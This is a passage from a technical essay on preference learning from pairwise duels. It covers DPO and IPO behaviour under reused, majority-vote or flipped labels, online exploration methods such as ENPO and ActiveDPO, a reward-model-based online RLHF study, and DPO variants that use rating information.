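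In a second experiment, simulated users compared rankings on queries from a real web-search dataset. The learner updated after every 1, 10 or 100 comparisons, with 10 million comparisons in total. Final ranking quality was 0.596, 0.589 and 0.595, respectively, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many small steps worked about as well as averaging within a batch, although the best step sizes were usually smaller for smaller batches.

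The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) says the algorithm has large variance because it relies on one random direction at a time. It describes a variant by Zhao and King that compares w + δu with w − δu instead of comparing one of them with w.

### Reused, predictable and flipped labels

The update is correct on average only if the outcome is independent of the current policy, given the pair. Reusing a label breaks this condition because the first update on that label makes the policy depend on the outcome.

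Suppose a prompt has two responses with p = 0.6, and the only recorded duel was won by y. Each further pass over this record treats p as 1. As shown earlier, DPO's margin then has no limit, while IPO stops at h = 1/(2τ). *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies DPO's unreachable target as a cause of overfitting.

If y′ had won instead, IPO's margin would have stopped at −1/(2τ). Weighting the two endpoints by their probabilities gives (p − 1/2)/τ, which is exactly IPO's target when p is known. IPO therefore reaches its target on average even when it reuses labels, because the solution of a least-squares problem is linear in the label, although the margin for a single pair can be far from the target. DPO's solution isn't linear, and its margin is finite only if both responses have won at least once. With p = 0.8 and three recorded duels, the same response wins all three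 52% of the time, which leaves DPO without a finite margin.

Reusing duels does less harm when the network lacks the capacity to memorise each outcome, because fitting shared parameters to many duels then averages out the noise, as in ordinary regression. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) refit the policy to all earlier duels in every round and add a bonus for exploring pairs about which those duels give little information.

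Fresh labels can be biased too. A judge that always picks the likelier winner removes the randomness from z, but also the information about how strong the preference is. This can reverse an update. Suppose y faces three equally common opponents and beats two of them with probability 0.55 and the third with probability 0.1. Its average win rate is 0.4, so the win-rate gradient lowers the probability of y. With the likelier winner as the label, y wins two of the three comparisons, so the update raises its probability.

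A majority vote has a milder form of the same bias. With three independent raters, a preference of 0.6 becomes 0.648, and 0.8 becomes 0.896. If the label is instead the fraction of raters who chose y, its average stays at p.

This distinction affects how to read the experiments in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, where DPO with binary labels won more comparisons than DPO with probabilities as labels. The paper assumes that the response labelled as the winner always has p of at least 1/2, so its experiments compare probabilities with the likelier winner, not with the outcomes of random duels. In the paper's toy problem, with 100 possible actions and 500,000 training examples, binary DPO favoured high-reward actions, while the most likely action under DPO with probabilities had a low reward. With that much data, random duels and probabilities should have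 led to nearly the same policy, which suggests that the binary labels in this problem were not random draws either.

Raters also make mistakes. If each label flips with probability q, the average of z − 1/2 becomes (1 − 2q)(p − 1/2). The win-rate gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2q. When 10% of labels flip, this factor is 0.8, and DPO's target margin for a pair with p = 0.8 falls from 1.39 to 1.05. At the same flip rate and p = 0.6, the number of duels at which the weight equals its standard error rises from 24 to 38.

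Mistakes that depend on the responses are more serious. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses dueling bandit gradient descent when a corruption c shifts the reward gap ρ, so that the win probability is σ(ρ + c). If raters mistake length for quality, c raises the longer response's win probability in every pair. DPO then fits ρ + c instead of ρ, and collecting more duels makes this fit more precise without removing the bias.

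### Using duels directly or fitting a model first

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner receives a prompt, chooses two responses and sees only which one won a noisy comparison. It distinguishes two settings. When a deployed assistant asks its users to compare responses, every response it shows should be good. When a developer pays raters, only the final policy matters, so even poor responses are worth showing if the comparison is informative.

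A direct method puts the outcome straight into the policy's loss. Online DPO does this, as does INPO, which uses a squared loss on pairs to approach the Nash equilibrium of the regularised game. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can need exponentially more duels as the penalty τ shrinks. At τ = 0.01 there is a problem on which, with 90% probability, INPO remains a constant distance from equilibrium after 1.8 billion duels. At τ = 0.1 the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the number of duels. INPO is slow on such problems because the policy almost never samples an important response, so replacing outcomes with exact win probabilities would not help.

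Nan and colleagues' own method, ENPO, still avoids training a preference model. It pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from an explorer, a policy chosen to expose weaknesses that previous comparisons missed. It also adds a term that raises the likelihood of the learner's recent samples, to keep exploration from destabilising the policy. They prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence. In their tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version did better than the other methods.

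Another direct method, *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), selects the pairs that raters see. It favors pairs with a large difference, βΔ, between the gradients of the two implicit rewards, and gives less weight to directions that earlier pairs have covered. The variance that a duel adds is proportional to ‖Δ‖², so the pairs that can move the policy most also add the most noise. Selection also changes the distribution of pairs, so the average update no longer follows the win-rate gradient, even though each label is still unbiased for its own pair.

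A model-based method instead trains a reward or preference model on the duels and updates the policy with the model's estimate, p̂. This removes the outcome noise from the policy update but adds an error of (p̂ − p)Δ. On a pair with p = 0.6, a single outcome has a mean squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of p, while a model that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01. The model is therefore as accurate on this pair as the average of 24 duels.

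The model's error doesn't average out, however. If its estimate for a pair is 0.5, the pair never contributes to the win-rate gradient, and if the estimate is 0.45, the pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction every time. Generating more responses cannot correct this, though more duels may. But a Bradley–Terry reward model will keep some error on cyclic preferences, however many duels it is trained on.

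The model can also score pairs that no rater has seen, so the policy can receive many more updates than there are duels.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined online duels with a reward model. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses and the method sent two of them to a rater. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the raters. This simulator turned the two responses' rewards into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew a winner at random with that probability.

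After each batch of 64 duels, the learner adjusted its own reward model to make the observed outcomes more likely. It then updated the policy with the new reward model's probabilities. With g(y) for the score vector of y, the policy update for an ordered pair is

( p̂(y≻y′) − 1/2 + ε ) g(y),

minus the gradient of a KL penalty. The small positive constant ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own parameters, so it doesn't tie the policy permanently to the starting model.

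Duel outcomes therefore affect the policy only through the reward model. The update formula is one-sided, but the method applies it to each pair in both orders. Leaving out the penalty, the two updates add up to

( p̂ − 1/2 + ε ) g(y) + ( 1/2 − p̂ + ε ) g(y′) = ( p̂ − 1/2 )Δ + ε( g(y) + g(y′) ).

The first term is the contrastive update for the win rate, and the second pushes both responses up. For example, with ε = 0.05, a pair with p̂ = 0.8 has coefficients of +0.35 and −0.25. At p̂ = 0.52 the coefficients are +0.07 and +0.03, so the update pushes both responses up. A tie now raises both responses equally instead of contributing nothing.

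Without the constant ε, the win rate of the online method rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than adding ε. The case for the constant is experimental, but the algebra suggests a possible reason it helps. For plain samples from the policy, g averages to zero, so the extra term would have no effect on average. But the sampler drew each token from only the five most likely ones, so the extra term moves probability from tokens outside the top five to those inside it. This could counteract the tendency of contrastive updates to move probability to text that nobody has judged.

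The most efficient version also chose which pairs to send to the rater. It added 100 small networks to the reward model and selected the pair on which their predicted preference probabilities varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, it had the rater compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two ways of saying "positive". With fewer than 20,000 duels, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

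Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. This is evidence for model-based learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing z with p̂. The method with a reward model also updated the policy on 256 pairs for every 64 duels, so about three quarters of the pairs had no label. It formed most of these pairs from one response with a high estimated reward and one with a low estimated reward, which gives a clearer contrast than two random samples.

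The simulated raters also made the reward model's task easier. Their preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which the learner's reward model also used, so cyclic preferences could not cause any error. The same simulator judged the final policies. The advantage might be smaller with human raters.

The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's win rates and projected that a million duels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. A billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 duels in the experiment.

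The same setup could directly compare hard labels (outcomes) with soft labels (probabilities) in online training. The simulator computes a probability before it draws each winner, so one policy could learn from the probabilities and another from the outcomes, with everything else the same.

### Ratings

Some raters report how much better the winner is. Llama 2's raters, for example, chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Such a rating contains more information than a duel outcome, but it isn't a probability.

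*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset from DPO's margin s, so the loss for a winner y is −log σ(s − aρ̂), where ρ̂ is the rated gap between the responses and a is a coefficient. The paper also allows other increasing functions of the gap. The weight on the pair is σ(aρ̂ − s) instead of σ(−s). At the start of training, when s = 0, an offset of 2 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.88, and the margin then has to grow larger before the weight becomes small.

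In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach the same loss by adding the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective. Their derivation shows that if the duels already follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward gap ρ, the policy's margin settles at ρ + aρ̂. With accurate ratings and a = 1, the offset doubles the final margin, as halving β would, because it adds the same preference a second time.

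Their other method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating as a separate noisy measurement of the gap. It adds a squared error to the DPO loss, with a variance V that is small when the ratings are reliable. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the methods compare as follows:

| Feedback on a pair | Multiplier of βΔ | Margin where the average update is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p − σ(s) | ρ |
| Duel | z − σ(s) | ρ |
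| Duel, with the rating as an offset | z − σ(s − aρ̂) | ρ + aρ̂ |
| Duel, with the rating as a measurement | z − σ(s) + (ρ̂ − s)/V | ρ, if ρ̂ = ρ |

Suppose y is the better response and wins a duel with probability p = 0.8, and an accurate rating gives the gap as log 4, or 1.39. If y loses the first duel, the DPO multiplier is −0.5. With V = 2, the rating adds 0.69, so the update still moves the policy towards y.

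Ratings are most useful for large reward gaps, where duels reveal little about the gap's size. Estimating a gap near zero to within a standard error of 1 takes about four duels. For a gap near 5, it takes about 150, because the weaker response wins less than 1% of the time and the learner needs some of those wins to estimate the gap. Viano and colleagues cite an error bound for DPO that reflects this difficulty, growing exponentially with the largest possible reward. In their theory, accurate ratings remove the exponential term.

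Both papers tested their methods on fixed datasets. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs. They looked for runs that no other run beat on both reward and distance from the starting model. The offset method produced all of these runs with the smallest and largest datasets and 66% with the middle one. Viano and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their two DPO-based methods had the best average win rates. These methods beat DPO and IPO, which use only duels, and a method that uses only ratings.

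Duel outcomes average to p without any calibration, but to use a rating such as "slightly better", a developer has to assume how large a reward gap it represents. If that assumption is wrong, every pair with that rating has the same error, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it.
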